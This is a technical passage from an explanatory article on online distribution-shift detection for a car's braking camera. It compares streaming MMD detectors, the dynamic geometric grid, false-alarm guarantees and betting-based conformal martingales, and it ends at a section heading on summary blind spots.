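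This way of storing a stream is a form of exponential histogram, which Mayur Datar and colleagues introduced in 2002 for counting recent events. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà's ADWIN (2007), short for adaptive windowing, uses it to detect changes. ADWIN keeps several blocks of each size and drops the oldest data when the averages of an older and a newer part of its window differ too much. The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. Statisticians had already used exponentially spaced starting times. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun (2025), in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features*, trace the first use of this spacing in online detection to Tze Leung Lai in 1995.

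ADWIN monitors the average of a single number. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy on Exponential Windows for Online Change Detection* (Kalinke, Heyden and colleagues, 2022) describes an extension that runs one copy for each feature and reports a change when enough copies detect one. The braking camera would need 512 copies, and they would still miss any change that left the average of every feature the same.

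### Online RFF-MMD

Online RFF-MMD, the method of Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun, can detect such changes because its blocks store sums of random Fourier features, the cosines and sines whose averages approximate the MMD. With 500 frequencies, each block holds 1,000 sums and a count. For every frame, the program takes four steps:

1. It converts the feature vector into 1,000 cosines and sines and puts them in a new block.
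2. At each boundary, it calculates the average on either side and the score given above.
3. If a score reaches the threshold, it raises an alarm and discards the blocks before that boundary.
4. It merges blocks of equal size.

The program tests every boundary in one pass over the blocks. It starts with all blocks on one side, moves them to the other one at a time, and updates the two totals after each move. For r frequencies and n inputs, the memory and the computation per input grow in proportion to r log n. The camera would have at most 29 boundaries to test in its first year. Comparing 1,000 numbers at each boundary takes much less work than the 256,000 multiplications that convert the frame.

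The method needs no training data, but without any it treats whatever the camera records first as normal. If a car spent its first weeks in fog, it would raise an alarm when the fog lifted. Engineers who have the training data can include it in the history before every split. This requires storing only the number of training images and the averages of their cosines and sines, which takes another 4 KB.

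### Thresholds and the guarantee on delay

Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun prove that the average run length is at least γ inputs if the threshold is

√2 + √(2 ln(4γ log₂(2γ)))

This holds for any distribution of independent inputs and any number of frequencies. For an average run length of one year, the threshold for the camera is 8.5. After a long normal history, the score is roughly the MMD times the square root of the number of frames since the change, so the alarm should come after about (8.5 / MMD)² frames.

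| MMD between old and new images | Frames before the alarm | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.41, the largest possible | 36 | 1.8 seconds |
| 0.59, a feature changing from 0 to ±1 | 206 | 10 seconds |
| 0.1 | 7,200 | 6 minutes |
| 0.01 | 721,000 | 10 hours |

One detector with one setting covers all these cases, which no single window could do. But even the largest possible change takes 1.8 seconds to detect, and a car at 95 kilometres an hour covers 48 metres in that time, so the braking function would still need a faster detector for sudden failures.

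A second threshold rises slowly with time and limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α. With α at 1%, the threshold reaches 9.8 after a year, so the delays in the table would be about a third longer.

With this second threshold, the delay is at most a constant times

ln(2η / α) / MMD²

with probability at least 1 − α, where η is the number of inputs before the change. Halving the MMD quadruples this bound, while a long normal history adds little. At α = 1%, the bound is only 30% higher for a change after a year than for one after a day. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun also prove that no detector with the same limit on false alarms can improve on this delay in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor.

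The guarantee assumes independent inputs from a bounded region and a single abrupt change. It also requires enough inputs before the change and enough frequencies. The required number of frequencies grows with 1/MMD⁴, so detecting a change with half the MMD takes 16 times as many. Engineers don't know the size of a future change, so they can't check whether they have enough inputs or frequencies. They can use as many frequencies as the computer can handle, because extra frequencies don't lengthen the delay, unlike too long a window, which can.

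The theorems also cover slightly different tests from those in the published algorithm. They assume splits exactly 1, 2, 4 and so on inputs back, but the algorithm tests the boundaries between its blocks. At the ninth input in the example with zeros and ones, the theorems' split four inputs back gives a score of 1.19, while the algorithm's only boundary gives 0.47. After a long normal history, later inputs soon create another usable boundary, so the algorithm should detect the change with a somewhat longer delay, although the paper does not prove this.

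### Tests on short streams

In simulations with 20 features, Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun drew 64 inputs from a bell curve, then switched to one of three other distributions. They compared Online RFF-MMD with NEWMA, Scan-B and a kernel version of CUSUM, all with windows of about 50 inputs. Online RFF-MMD had the shortest average detection delay for all three distributions, although Scan-B and the kernel CUSUM had received 1,000 extra inputs from the bell curve in advance. It also had the shortest delay when a stream of handwritten zeros switched to any of the other nine digits.

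These comparisons used thresholds set by simulation. When Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun set the thresholds by formula instead, detection delays on the digits were longer. The method still detected every change reliably except the switch from 0 to 5 at a guaranteed average run length of 100,000.

The results show that Online RFF-MMD works well on short streams, but a history of 64 inputs is too short to test its main advantage, which is detecting small changes after a long normal period. Kalinke and Gavioli-Akilagun measured its running time on streams of up to 250,000 inputs, with one feature each, and found that it grew logarithmically, as expected.

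### MMD on exponential windows

MMD on exponential windows (MMDEW), the 2022 method of Kalinke and colleagues, uses the same doubling blocks but compares inputs directly with a kernel instead of through cosines and sines. Each block stores the sum of the kernel over all pairs of its own inputs. It also stores, for each older block, the sum over all pairs between the two blocks. When blocks A and B merge, the new sum is

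sum within A + sum within B + 2 × (sum between A and B)

The program already has all three numbers, so merging takes little work and the MMD at each boundary is exact. But it has to compare each new input with every earlier one, so it would have to keep the whole history.

MMDEW avoids this by keeping only a few randomly chosen inputs from each block. A block that covers 1,024 inputs keeps ten of them. The stored sums still include comparisons made before MMDEW discarded the other inputs, so the sum within that block covers about 48,000 pairs, compared with 100 for the ten inputs alone and about a million for the full block.

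The total memory grows with the square of the logarithm of time, because both the number of blocks and the number of inputs kept in the largest block grow with the logarithm. The paper loosely describes this as logarithmic. For the camera, this is at most about 400 feature vectors, or 0.8 MB, in the first year. MMDEW needs no frequency table and works with kernels for text or networks as well as for lists of numbers, but its estimates are noisier than the exact MMD.

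Kalinke and colleagues tested MMDEW on six data sets, including three image collections and recordings from gas sensors and smartphones. They sorted each data set by class and treated the start of each new class as a change. When the allowed detection delay was the average gap between changes, MMDEW had the highest F1 score on all six data sets. When the allowed delay was a quarter of that gap, it had the highest score on four. NEWMA and Scan-B detected changes sooner but raised far too many alarms. MMDEW responds more slowly partly because it uses a cautious threshold that is valid for any distribution. Every method was run with its best settings for each data set, which engineers could not know in advance.

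### Split points that stay in place

Merging can delete the boundary closest to a change just when the detector needs it. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (Moen, 2025) avoids this by using a different set of split points, called the dynamic geometric grid.

Moen's method applies to any score that a program can calculate from two sums, one over the inputs before the split and one over those after it. The program may transform the inputs before summing them. Summing the untransformed inputs is enough to detect a change in the mean, and summing products of pairs of features reveals a change in covariance. The cosines and sines used in Online RFF-MMD also fit this form.

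If S_j is the sum of the first j transformed inputs, the sum after a split at j is S_t − S_j, where t is the current time. The detector therefore needs the current sum and one stored sum per split point. The next table lists the split points for two possible grids.

| Inputs so far | Splits 1, 2, 4 and 8 inputs back | Dynamic geometric grid |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1, 5, 7, 8 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 10 | 2, 6, 8, 9 | 3, 5, 7, 8, 9 |
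| 11 | 3, 7, 9, 10 | 5, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 12 | 4, 8, 10, 11 | 5, 7, 9, 10, 11 |

In the middle column, every split moves forward by one at each step. The program doesn't use the sums for splits 2 and 6 at the ninth input, but it needs them at the tenth. Because it can't safely delete a sum it might need later, its memory grows with the length of the stream.

Each row in the right-hand column contains only the newest split point and split points from the row above. Once the program drops a split point, such as 6 or 3, that point never returns, so the program can delete its sum. A small number of split points per row would not be enough to save memory if dropped ones could return, because the program would have to keep their sums.

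The grid divides the past into ranges of 2 to 3 inputs back, 4 to 7, 8 to 15 and so on, and keeps at most two split points in each. Moen proves that the total after t inputs is always below 3 ln t. After 631 million frames the grid has 57 split points, compared with a limit of about 61.

For any change in the more recent half of the record, the grid also contains a split between half as far back and exactly as far back as the change. At most a third of the inputs before that split come from after the change, so the difference between the averages is at least two thirds of its full size. In the earlier example, the grid's best score at the ninth input is 1.19, compared with 0.47 for the merged blocks and 1.49 for a full scan.

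Suppose that the average of one feature shifts by φ after τ inputs and that the noise is at most of size σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, Moen's detector finds the shift within a constant times

(σ² / φ²) ln(2τ / δ)

inputs. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most δ. No detector with this false-alarm limit can improve on the delay by more than a constant factor. An earlier detector had the same guarantee but needed memory in proportion to t.

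Moen measured how much skipping split points hurts detection on simulated streams of 20,000 inputs with one feature. The grid took slightly longer than a full scan to detect the smallest shifts but otherwise performed almost equally well. With 100 features, the grid was about as fast as the best specialised detectors for changes in the mean.

For some problems with a single feature, a family of methods called FOCuS gives the same result as a full scan, with memory that grows only logarithmically. It does this by discarding only starting times that can never again give the highest score. With p features, however, the number of starting times it must keep grows with the pth power of the logarithm, so it cannot be used for the camera's 512 features.

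The memory and computation the grid needs also depend on the type of change. To look for changes in the covariance of all 512 features, the camera would have to store about 60 MB of sums and do billions of calculations per frame.

Moen applied a covariance detector to daily exchange rates for ten currencies from 2000 to 2026. It raised six alarms, four of them between October and December 2008, during the financial crisis. The first of those four came about two and a half weeks after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Moen had set the alarm threshold using simulated data that followed a bell curve. When the threshold was set using simulated data with more extreme values, the detector raised only two alarms, so the result depends heavily on what engineers assume about ordinary data.

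### The gridcp package

*gridcp* (Moen, Nielsen and colleagues, August 2026) presents a Python package for the dynamic grid. The package includes nine tests and accepts others that use running sums. A large part of the work is setting the thresholds, which the package does by simulating normal streams or by resampling recorded data.

To check this procedure, Moen and colleagues simulated 20,000 normal streams of 100 inputs and chose the threshold that 5% of them exceeded. They then ran the detector on 100,000 new streams of 10,000 inputs. The share of streams with a false alarm stayed close to 5%, because the threshold rises with the logarithm of time, which makes late false alarms rare. This test used independent inputs with one feature. A second procedure sets a constant threshold for a chosen average run length, and the resulting averages were also close to the targets of 10, 100 and 1,000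 inputs.

On one core of a recent laptop, the package's detector for changes in the mean of 1,000 features took 0.04 milliseconds per input, far less than the 50 milliseconds between camera frames. This excludes the time needed to compute the features with a neural network and convert them into cosines and sines.

The longest real test used sound sensors in rooms with heating and ventilation equipment. One sensor took a reading every minute for about two years, roughly a million in total. The detector processed them all in 12 seconds and caught every time the equipment switched on (about 90 decibels) or off (about 70 decibels). It also raised alarms for small changes while the equipment was running, and Moen and colleagues suggest filtering these out by size.

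The test shows that the whole procedure runs easily on a long stream. It is weak evidence of sensitivity because a 20-decibel difference is obvious and the paper does not report how many of the smaller alarms were false. The braking camera would also produce a million frames in about 14 hours.

### The braking camera after a year

The next table compares the memory that each method would need for the camera after 631 million frames.

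| What the detector keeps | Size |
|---|---|
| Every feature vector | 1.29 TB |
| Online RFF-MMD, up to 30 blocks of 1,000 numbers | 120 KB |
| Dynamic grid, 58 sums of 1,000 numbers | 464 KB |
| MMDEW, about 400 feature vectors | 0.8 MB |
| 500 random frequencies, for the first two methods | 1.02 MB |

Online RFF-MMD needs about 1.1 MB including the frequencies, a millionth of the full record. Ten years of operation would add three more blocks, or 12 KB.

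The number of blocks rises and falls as they merge. After 630,720,000 frames there are only eight, and the oldest covers the first 311 days, so the summary can no longer show when in that period a change began.

The figure for the dynamic grid assumes eight-byte floating-point numbers because the grid's sums run from the first frame. A four-byte floating-point number cannot count in steps of one beyond about 16.8 million, and the camera produces that many frames in ten days. The block method mostly adds sums of similar size, so four-byte numbers are accurate enough for it.

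A much smaller detector could apply the grid to a single nonconformity score per frame, such as the distance to the nearest prototype. Its 58 sums would take less than half a kilobyte. It would detect only changes that alter the average score, but it would run on almost any computer.

### Tests that need the individual inputs

Some common tests cannot be computed from running sums. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney tests depend on the sorted order of all the values, so a new input can change the rank of every earlier one. Permutation tests repeatedly shuffle the original data, and other tests use the distances between all pairs of inputs.

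Engineers can often approximate these tests with sums. One of gridcp's tests counts how many values fall below each of several fixed levels, which roughly describes the whole distribution. Random Fourier features similarly approximate a comparison of pairs with sums. Engineers have to choose the levels or frequencies before monitoring begins, and they cannot recover details that their choice left out.

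### Neighbouring frames are not independent

The assumption of independent inputs is a more serious problem for the camera. Suppose the car waits at a red light, so that the frames are almost identical. With a Gaussian kernel whose width equals the median distance between frames, the similarity between two unrelated frames is typically about 0.61. The squared MMD between the waiting scene and the past year is then roughly 1 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.39. At a threshold of 8.5, Online RFF-MMD would raise an alarm after 185 frames, or about nine seconds, so a false alarm could occur at the first long red light even though the formula gives an average of one year between false alarms.

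A higher threshold might solve the problem. Moen notes that, for one test of the mean on normally distributed data, a suitable threshold depends on a limit on the total correlation between each input and all the others. How to estimate that limit from a stream and how much delay would result are open questions.

gridcp resamples recorded data in short stretches of neighbouring inputs, which preserves some of their dependence. By default, the number of inputs in each stretch is the cube root of the number in the recording. For one day of camera data, this is 120 frames, or six seconds, which is shorter than many waits at a red light. Engineers would have to set a much longer stretch and record enough ordinary driving to fill it with varied scenes.

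They could also give the detector one frame a minute. A short wait would contribute only a frame or two, and a year would produce 525,600 inputs and at most 20 blocks. For an average run length of a year, the threshold would fall to 7.3, but even the largest possible change would take about 27 minutes to detect. That is quick enough for a lens that becomes dirty over several weeks. A separate detector that scores every frame would check for sudden failures.

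## Keeping false alarms rare over a long deployment

Papers on shift detectors define their false-alarm limits differently, so a 1% limit can mean several false alarms a minute or none in the life of the car.

### What a false-alarm limit covers

A per-window limit restricts false alarms in each short group of frames separately. A limit on the average run length sets how long the detector must run, on average, before a false alarm. The strictest limit caps the probability that the detector ever raises a false alarm. The table applies all three to braking cameras in continuous operation, assuming in the first two rows that the detector restarts after each alarm.

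| Limit | One car in a year | 100,000 cars in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of six-frame windows | up to 6.3 million flagged windows | up to 631 billion flagged windows |
| Average run length of one year | about one false alarm | about 100,000 false alarms |
| 1% chance of ever raising one | at most a 1% chance | at most 1,000 cars affected, on average |

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) monitored learned filters that screen requests to language models. Leong also warns that if a rule limits the false alarm rate in each window separately, the chance of at least one false alarm over a long run is higher than the stated rate.

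An average run length is easier to interpret, but it must be far longer than the life of the car to make a false alarm unlikely. For a 1% chance of a false alarm in ten years, the average run length must be about 1,000 years.

A limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm holds only until the detector restarts. If the software restarts whenever the driver turns on the car, a 1% limit applies to each drive separately, and a car that makes two drives a day could raise about seven false alarms a year. The detector therefore has to save its accumulated evidence, which may be a single number, between drives.

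### The harmonic mean of six p-values

Yang and colleagues, whose prototype detector combines six frames at a time, set a limit per window. They use the harmonic mean of the p-values:

n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

Suppose a bicycle comes into view and the six p-values are 0.40, 0.02, 0.01, 0.006, 0.005 and 0.004. Their reciprocals add up to 769, so the harmonic mean is 6/769 = 0.0078. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smallest values, whereas the ordinary mean is pulled up to 0.074 by the first frame, which was still normal.

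The detector compares this result with a critical value slightly below the intended false-alarm rate. For six frames and a rate of 1%, the formula that Yang and colleagues use gives a critical value of about 0.0094, so the example triggers an alarm. A single extreme frame can also trigger one. With 1,000 calibration scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001, and one frame with that p-value plus five with p-values of 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 0.0059.

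An earlier detector from the same group used Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values and requires them to be independent. Suppose the car is standing still and all six frames are identical, each with a p-value of 0.05. Together they contain no more evidence than one frame, but Fisher's method treats them as independent and gives a combined p-value of 0.0003. The harmonic mean stays at 0.05. With identical frames and a threshold of 1%, Fisher's method would raise a false alarm on 11% of normal windows, compared with 0.94% for the harmonic mean.

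### One calibration set for every frame

Valid p-values, meaning ones that each keep to their own false-alarm limit, are not quite enough to guarantee the 1% limit, although Yang and colleagues state that they are. Suppose that whenever the first frame's p-value, x, is below 0.0188, the six frames' p-values alternate between x and 0.0188 − x, and that otherwise all six are equal. Each p-value is still valid, but the harmonic mean is at or below 0.0094 whenever x is below 0.0188, so 1.9% of normal windows trigger an alarm.

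Real frames are unlikely to follow such a pattern. Their p-values tend to move together, because neighbouring frames resemble each other and all frames share a calibration set. If the calibration scores happen to be low, all new frames look slightly too unusual. The harmonic mean handles this type of dependence fairly well, so the 1% limit should hold approximately, on average over possible calibration sets.

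As with single p-values, the false-alarm rate for a particular calibration set can be higher. On average, 1 normal frame in 1,001 scores above all 1,000 calibration scores, but for 5% of calibration sets the rate is at least 3 in 1,000. One such frame is enough to trigger an alarm and stays in the window for six frames, so at that rate about 1.8% of normal windows would trigger an alarm for this reason alone. If the carmaker installs the same calibration scores in every car, the whole fleet has the same increase in false alarms.

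### Testing by betting

To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, statisticians imagine a gambler who starts with wealth 1 and bets at every frame that the data are not normal. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, where p is the frame's p-value. If the frames are normal, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. If fog lowers the p-values to 0.1, each frame multiplies the wealth by 1.4.

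A martingale is a quantity that stays the same on average, like wealth in a fair game, and a conformal test martingale is one built from bets on conformal p-values. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) splits the wealth among a bet that p-values will be too low, the opposite bet and no bet, so its detector can also respond to p-values that are too high.

By Ville's inequality, published in 1939, a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and makes only fair bets has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If 10,000 cars with normal data each start with a wealth of 1 and stop on reaching 100, their total wealth stays at 10,000 on average because the bets are fair. So on average at most 100 cars can reach 100, since more than that would together hold over 10,000.

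A betting-based detector that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the wealth starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.4 per frame, it reaches 79 after 13 frames and 111 after 14, so the alarm comes after 0.7 seconds. For a limit of one in a million, the wealth has to reach a million, which takes 42 frames, or 2.1 seconds. The detector needs far fewer calibration scores than a threshold on single frames would, because it accumulates evidence across frames.

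On normal data, the betting factor 1.5 − p averages 1, but typical wealth still falls by about 4.4% per frame because reversing a loss takes a larger percentage gain. After a minute of normal driving, typical wealth is below 10⁻²³, and the gambler has to recover that loss before an alarm is possible. A conformal CUSUM prevents this by keeping the wealth from falling below its starting value. Ville's inequality then no longer applies, so the detector can guarantee only an average run length.

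### Ranking against all past scores

The standard conformal martingale adds each new score to the calibration set, so it ranks each frame against all earlier frames. If normal frames are independent draws from one distribution, the p-values are independent and the bets are exactly fair.

The set of scores grows by only one number per frame, which for the braking camera would add up to 2.5 GB in a year. The detector could instead round each score to one of 1,000 fixed levels, keep a count for each level, and break ties at random. The counts would take up 8 KB, and the p-values would still be exactly valid.

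Contamination is the more serious problem. After a change, the new scores also enter the reference set, which makes later frames look more normal. Suppose the set holds 1,000 normal scores and a change lowers the average p-value from 0.5 to 0.4. After 1,000 changed frames, half of the scores in the set come from after the change, and the average p-value has risen to 0.45. After 9,000 frames, or seven and a half minutes, it is 0.49.

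A longer normal history dilutes the contamination. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) splits the rank of a new score into a part from scores before the change and a part from scores after it. After a year of normal driving, an hour of fog contributes only about 0.01% of the scores, so contamination mainly affects the detection of changes that come early.

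A change present from the first frame is the hardest to detect. If someone fits the camera at the wrong angle in the factory and the reference starts empty, all the frames are consistent and there is no change between them to detect. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) tested conformal martingales on shifts that reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. When the shift was present from the start, the martingales did not grow. When some normal data came first, they detected the shift in only a small fraction of runs.

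### Paying for a fixed calibration set

A fixed calibration set cannot become contaminated, and 1,000 scores take only 4 KB. However, it describes the normal distribution imperfectly, and the gambler can exploit the error. With 1,000 scores, the average p-value of normal frames typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.009. A gambler who knew the direction and size of this error could reach a wealth of 100 after about 9,200 normal frames, or eight minutes. This time grows in proportion to the size of the calibration set, so even with a million scores, a false alarm would come after about five days.

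Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, solve this by charging the gambler for every bet. Before scaling, their bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + η(p − 0.5) − |η|ε

where η is the size and direction of the bet and ε is a bound on the error of the calibration set. With n calibration scores, one standard choice is

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

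This bound holds for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets. With 1,000 scores and δ = 10%, the value used in the experiments, ε is 0.039. The gambler makes money only if the average p-value differs from 0.5 by more than ε, so the detector cannot build up evidence for smaller changes.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is guaranteed to be at most α only if the bound holds for the calibration set in the car. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, the overall chance could be as high as 14.5%. To keep it below 1%, engineers could set both α and δ to 0.5%, which would raise ε to 0.055.

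Shaer and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs damaged with noise, blur, weather effects and the like. They used an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. The new method detected the damage sooner than a standard conformal martingale when it had 500 or more calibration images, but not when it had 100, because the method then deducted too much for each bet.

### Exact odds instead of a charge

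Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the charge by working out the correct odds. The n calibration scores divide the range of possible scores into n + 1 gaps. A gap that has already received many normal frames is probably wide, so it is likely to receive more. If N of the first t − 1 frames fell in a certain gap, the next normal frame falls there with probability

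(N + 1) / (n + t)

Three calibration scores create four gaps, and the first frame's score has a probability of 1/4 of falling in each. If it falls in the top gap, the next frame's score has a probability of 2/5 of falling there and 1/5 of falling in each of the others. Bets at these odds are exactly fair even though all frames share the same calibration set. The detector stores only the calibration scores and one count per gap, about 8 KB for 1,000 scores.

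Kuang and Xia repeated the simulations of Shaer and colleagues and compared how many inputs each method needed to detect 80% of the changes. Their detector needed 10 to 23% fewer inputs than the method with the charge. The gap was much larger with small calibration sets. On damaged photographs from a smaller collection, with 30 calibration images, their detector needed 23 inputs, a standard conformal martingale needed 61, and the method with the charge needed 3,757.

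The bets in these comparisons were on the average rank, so they cannot detect a change that makes very low and very high scores equally more common. For such changes, Kuang and Xia use a second bet, on how far each rank is from the middle. When only the spread or shape of the scores changed, this bet detected the change within 1,000 inputs in nearly all runs, while the bets on the average rank almost never did. A detector can split its starting wealth equally between the two bets, which at worst doubles the wealth that the better bet has to reach.

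The exact odds have drawbacks too. The counts include frames from after a change, so the expected gain from a bet shrinks about as fast as it does with a growing reference. The false-alarm limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, as it does for a single conformal p-value. Kuang and Xia prove that if a detector must meet the limit for every calibration set and every distribution of normal data, its chance of detecting any change can never exceed that limit. Shaer and colleagues avoid this restriction by allowing the limit to fail for a fraction δ of calibration sets.

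A fixed calibration set also limits what any such detector can find, however long it runs. The stream eventually provides enough data to learn the new distribution in full, but the detector has only n examples of the old one. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and their average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 1,000 calibration scores and a 1% limit on false alarms, no method that works for all distributions has more than an 80% chance of ever detecting the rise. With 100 scores, the maximum is 9%.

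### Changes after a long normal period

Wealth lost during normal driving is the other main cause of delay. Shaer and colleagues adjust the size of the bet to recent data and cancel any bet below a chosen minimum, but random variation still causes some losing bets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) replaces these adjustments with a method whose only settings are α and δ.

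Liu and colleagues treat each bet as an investment. The gambler can divide wealth among three assets: cash, one that gains when p-values are high, and one that gains when they are low. A universal portfolio, which Thomas Cover introduced in 1991, averages all fixed mixtures of these assets, giving more weight to those that would have earned more so far. Liu and colleagues start a new universal portfolio at every frame. Each portfolio holds its share of the original wealth of 1 as cash until it starts, so the one that starts just after the distribution shifts has lost nothing on earlier bets.

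The shares must add up to 1 over an unlimited number of frames, so later ones have to be smaller. The share for frame s is roughly 0.69 / (s × (ln s)²), which is about three trillionths after a year. Even this small share recovers quickly, because wealth grows exponentially after a change. The next table compares this method with a gambler who bets 1.5 − p at every frame. It assumes that each frame after the change multiplies the wealth by 1.4 and that the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100. It leaves out the charge for calibration error and the time needed to find the right bet.

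| Normal driving before the change | Same bet at every frame | New portfolio at every frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 1 minute | 8.8 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| 1 hour | 8 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 1 day | 3.2 hours | 3.7 seconds |
| 1 year | 49 days | 4.7 seconds |

Experiments by Liu and colleagues show the same pattern, though less extreme, because the older method adapts its bets. In a simulation where the average score rose by one standard deviation, the older method's median delay was 24 inputs when the change came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal inputs. The new method's delay grew by only about 2 to 4 inputs each time the normal period became 2.7 times longer. On ImageNet-C, with 1,000 calibration images and 8,000 undamaged images before the change, the new method took 51 images to detect the change and the older one took 245.

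Liu and colleagues prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, the detection delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change, even when the old and new distributions are both known exactly. The limit α covers an unlimited future, so the detector must require stronger evidence as time passes. The delay can stay constant if the detector guarantees only an average run length, because that guarantee does not limit the total probability of a false alarm.

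The proved bound on the delay of Kuang and Xia's detector includes a term that grows with the square root of the length of the normal period, so this term is 19 times as large after a year as after a day. Neither paper tests the other's method, so it is unclear which would detect a shift faster in a car.

The method of Liu and colleagues would need too much memory and computing time to run continuously on the braking camera. Calculating the portfolios exactly for T frames takes memory proportional to T² and time proportional to T² ln T, compared with T³ for a direct calculation. It was 5.7 times faster than the direct calculation at 12,000 frames, which is only ten minutes of video.

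An approximation could use much less memory. For any fixed mixture of assets, the combined wealth of all the portfolios started so far is a single number. At each frame, the program multiplies this number by the mixture's return and adds the share for the next portfolio. A detector that tracked 200 mixtures instead of all possible ones would need 200 numbers, or 1.6 KB, however long it ran. The false-alarm limit would still hold, because it applies to any bets chosen before the frame arrives, but the proved delay would not carry over unchanged.

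### Adapting to harmless changes

Some changes do not need an alarm. If the share of dusk images rises from 5% to 50% in December, the braking function may still work well. Prinster and colleagues let the detector adapt to mild changes by reweighting the calibration scores. Each dusk score would count 10 times as much as before, and each daylight score about half as much. The new mixture would then look normal, and the wealth would increase only if there were a change that reweighting could not account for.

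WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, and when it detects a shift, the program starts adapting the weights. The other uses the network's prediction errors and raises the alarm. If the second martingale grows but the first does not, the correct answers for familiar inputs have probably changed. Measuring prediction errors requires the correct answers, so the braking function could use this method only if another sensor supplied the true distance.

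The weights are hard to estimate when there are many features. Leong used a similar weighting step with four filters for language models, and it failed without warning for three of them. The program that estimated the weights could separate old and new inputs perfectly, so it gave every calibration example the same minimum weight. Reducing the features to 32 numbers helped with one type of shift. A feature vector of 512 numbers could cause the same failure in the braking camera.

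Prinster and colleagues also corrected their theory, because earlier versions of the paper omitted an assumption that the false-alarm guarantee requires. They report that the correction does not affect the experiments.

### Guessing which drive is more recent

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method for robots that bets on a neural network's predictions instead of on p-values. The method treats a whole run of the robot, such as one taxi along a runway, as a single data point. After each run, the network receives that run and an older one in random order and predicts which is more recent. If nothing has changed, it will be right half the time on average.

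A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100, so 13 correct guesses in a row are enough to trigger it. Over a longer period, the wealth grows only if more than 62% of the guesses are right.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on simulated aircraft and on a floating robot that imitates a spacecraft. It detected gradual changes up to 11 times faster than an earlier conformal martingale, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, probably because the network learns which image features are changing, while the earlier method used a fixed score.

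The method needs more storage than the others. The network keeps training after each run, so the robot must keep old runs as well as new ones. The robot also needs a supply of older runs that the network has not seen. If it reuses the same few runs, the guesses are no longer independent, which is the same problem that a fixed calibration set causes for p-values. Luo and colleagues intend the method for gradual changes over many runs, not for emergencies during a run.

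### Dependence between frames

The betting-based guarantees assume that normal inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Camera frames violate this assumption, and the resulting errors can be far larger than those from a shared calibration set.

Suppose the car passes through a new scene every five seconds, and one ordinary scene in ten, such as a street with unusual buildings, has p-values of 0.1 or less throughout. Each frame of such a scene multiplies the wealth by at least 1.4. According to the last table, the method with a new portfolio at every frame then needs at most 93 frames to raise an alarm, even after a year, and the scene lasts 100 frames. About 70% of cars would therefore raise a false alarm in their first minute, despite a nominal false-alarm limit of 1% for the life of the car.

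Better odds or a larger calibration set would not help, because the test correctly detects that the frames are not independent draws from the normal distribution. In one simulation, Shaer and colleagues used a steady process in which each value was 0.7 times the previous one plus noise. They counted an alarm on this stream as a success, but on the road it would be a false alarm, because neighbouring values there always resemble each other.

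The limit per window is less sensitive to this problem, because bursts of false alarms do not change the average share of flagged windows. The harmonic mean accounts for dependence among the six frames of a window. But the limit does not guarantee a 1% rate during any particular hour, since an hour in a tunnel is not a random sample of all driving. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* notes that researchers have extended conformal methods to data whose order matters, but that the resulting guarantees are sometimes only approximate.

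Using only one frame a minute, as with Online RFF-MMD, would help here too, but collecting the 14 inputs in the example would then take 14 minutes. Engineers could go further and calculate one score per drive, following Luo and colleagues. A car with two drives a day would then take a week to raise the alarm, so this suits only slow changes. The calibration set would also have to consist of whole drives. Even drives are not fully independent, since a snowy fortnight affects every drive in it.

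Engineers can also set the threshold from recorded data. Leong ran a sliding-window detector on 50 normal streams and set the threshold so that about 3% of them would exceed it. Between 2% and 9.5% of further normal streams caused a false alarm, depending on the filter. When the normal traffic was more varied than the calibration data, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the detector on representative traffic. For a car, representative data would have to include tunnels, traffic jams and all four seasons.

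Such a threshold is reliable only for the length of time that the recordings cover. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of cars raise a false alarm in a year, a carmaker would have to run about 300 cars for a year without a single false alarm. The cars would also have to drive in different places, because 300 cars in the same city would all drive through the same fog.

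## Changes that a summary cannot reveal

A detector that rarely raises false alarms can still miss a real change, because its summary discards most of what the camera recorded. A blind spot is a pair of different distributions that give the same summary. If the stream switches from one to the other, the summary varies only by chance, so the detector cannot reveal the change at any threshold, however long it runs.

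### Equal means and variances

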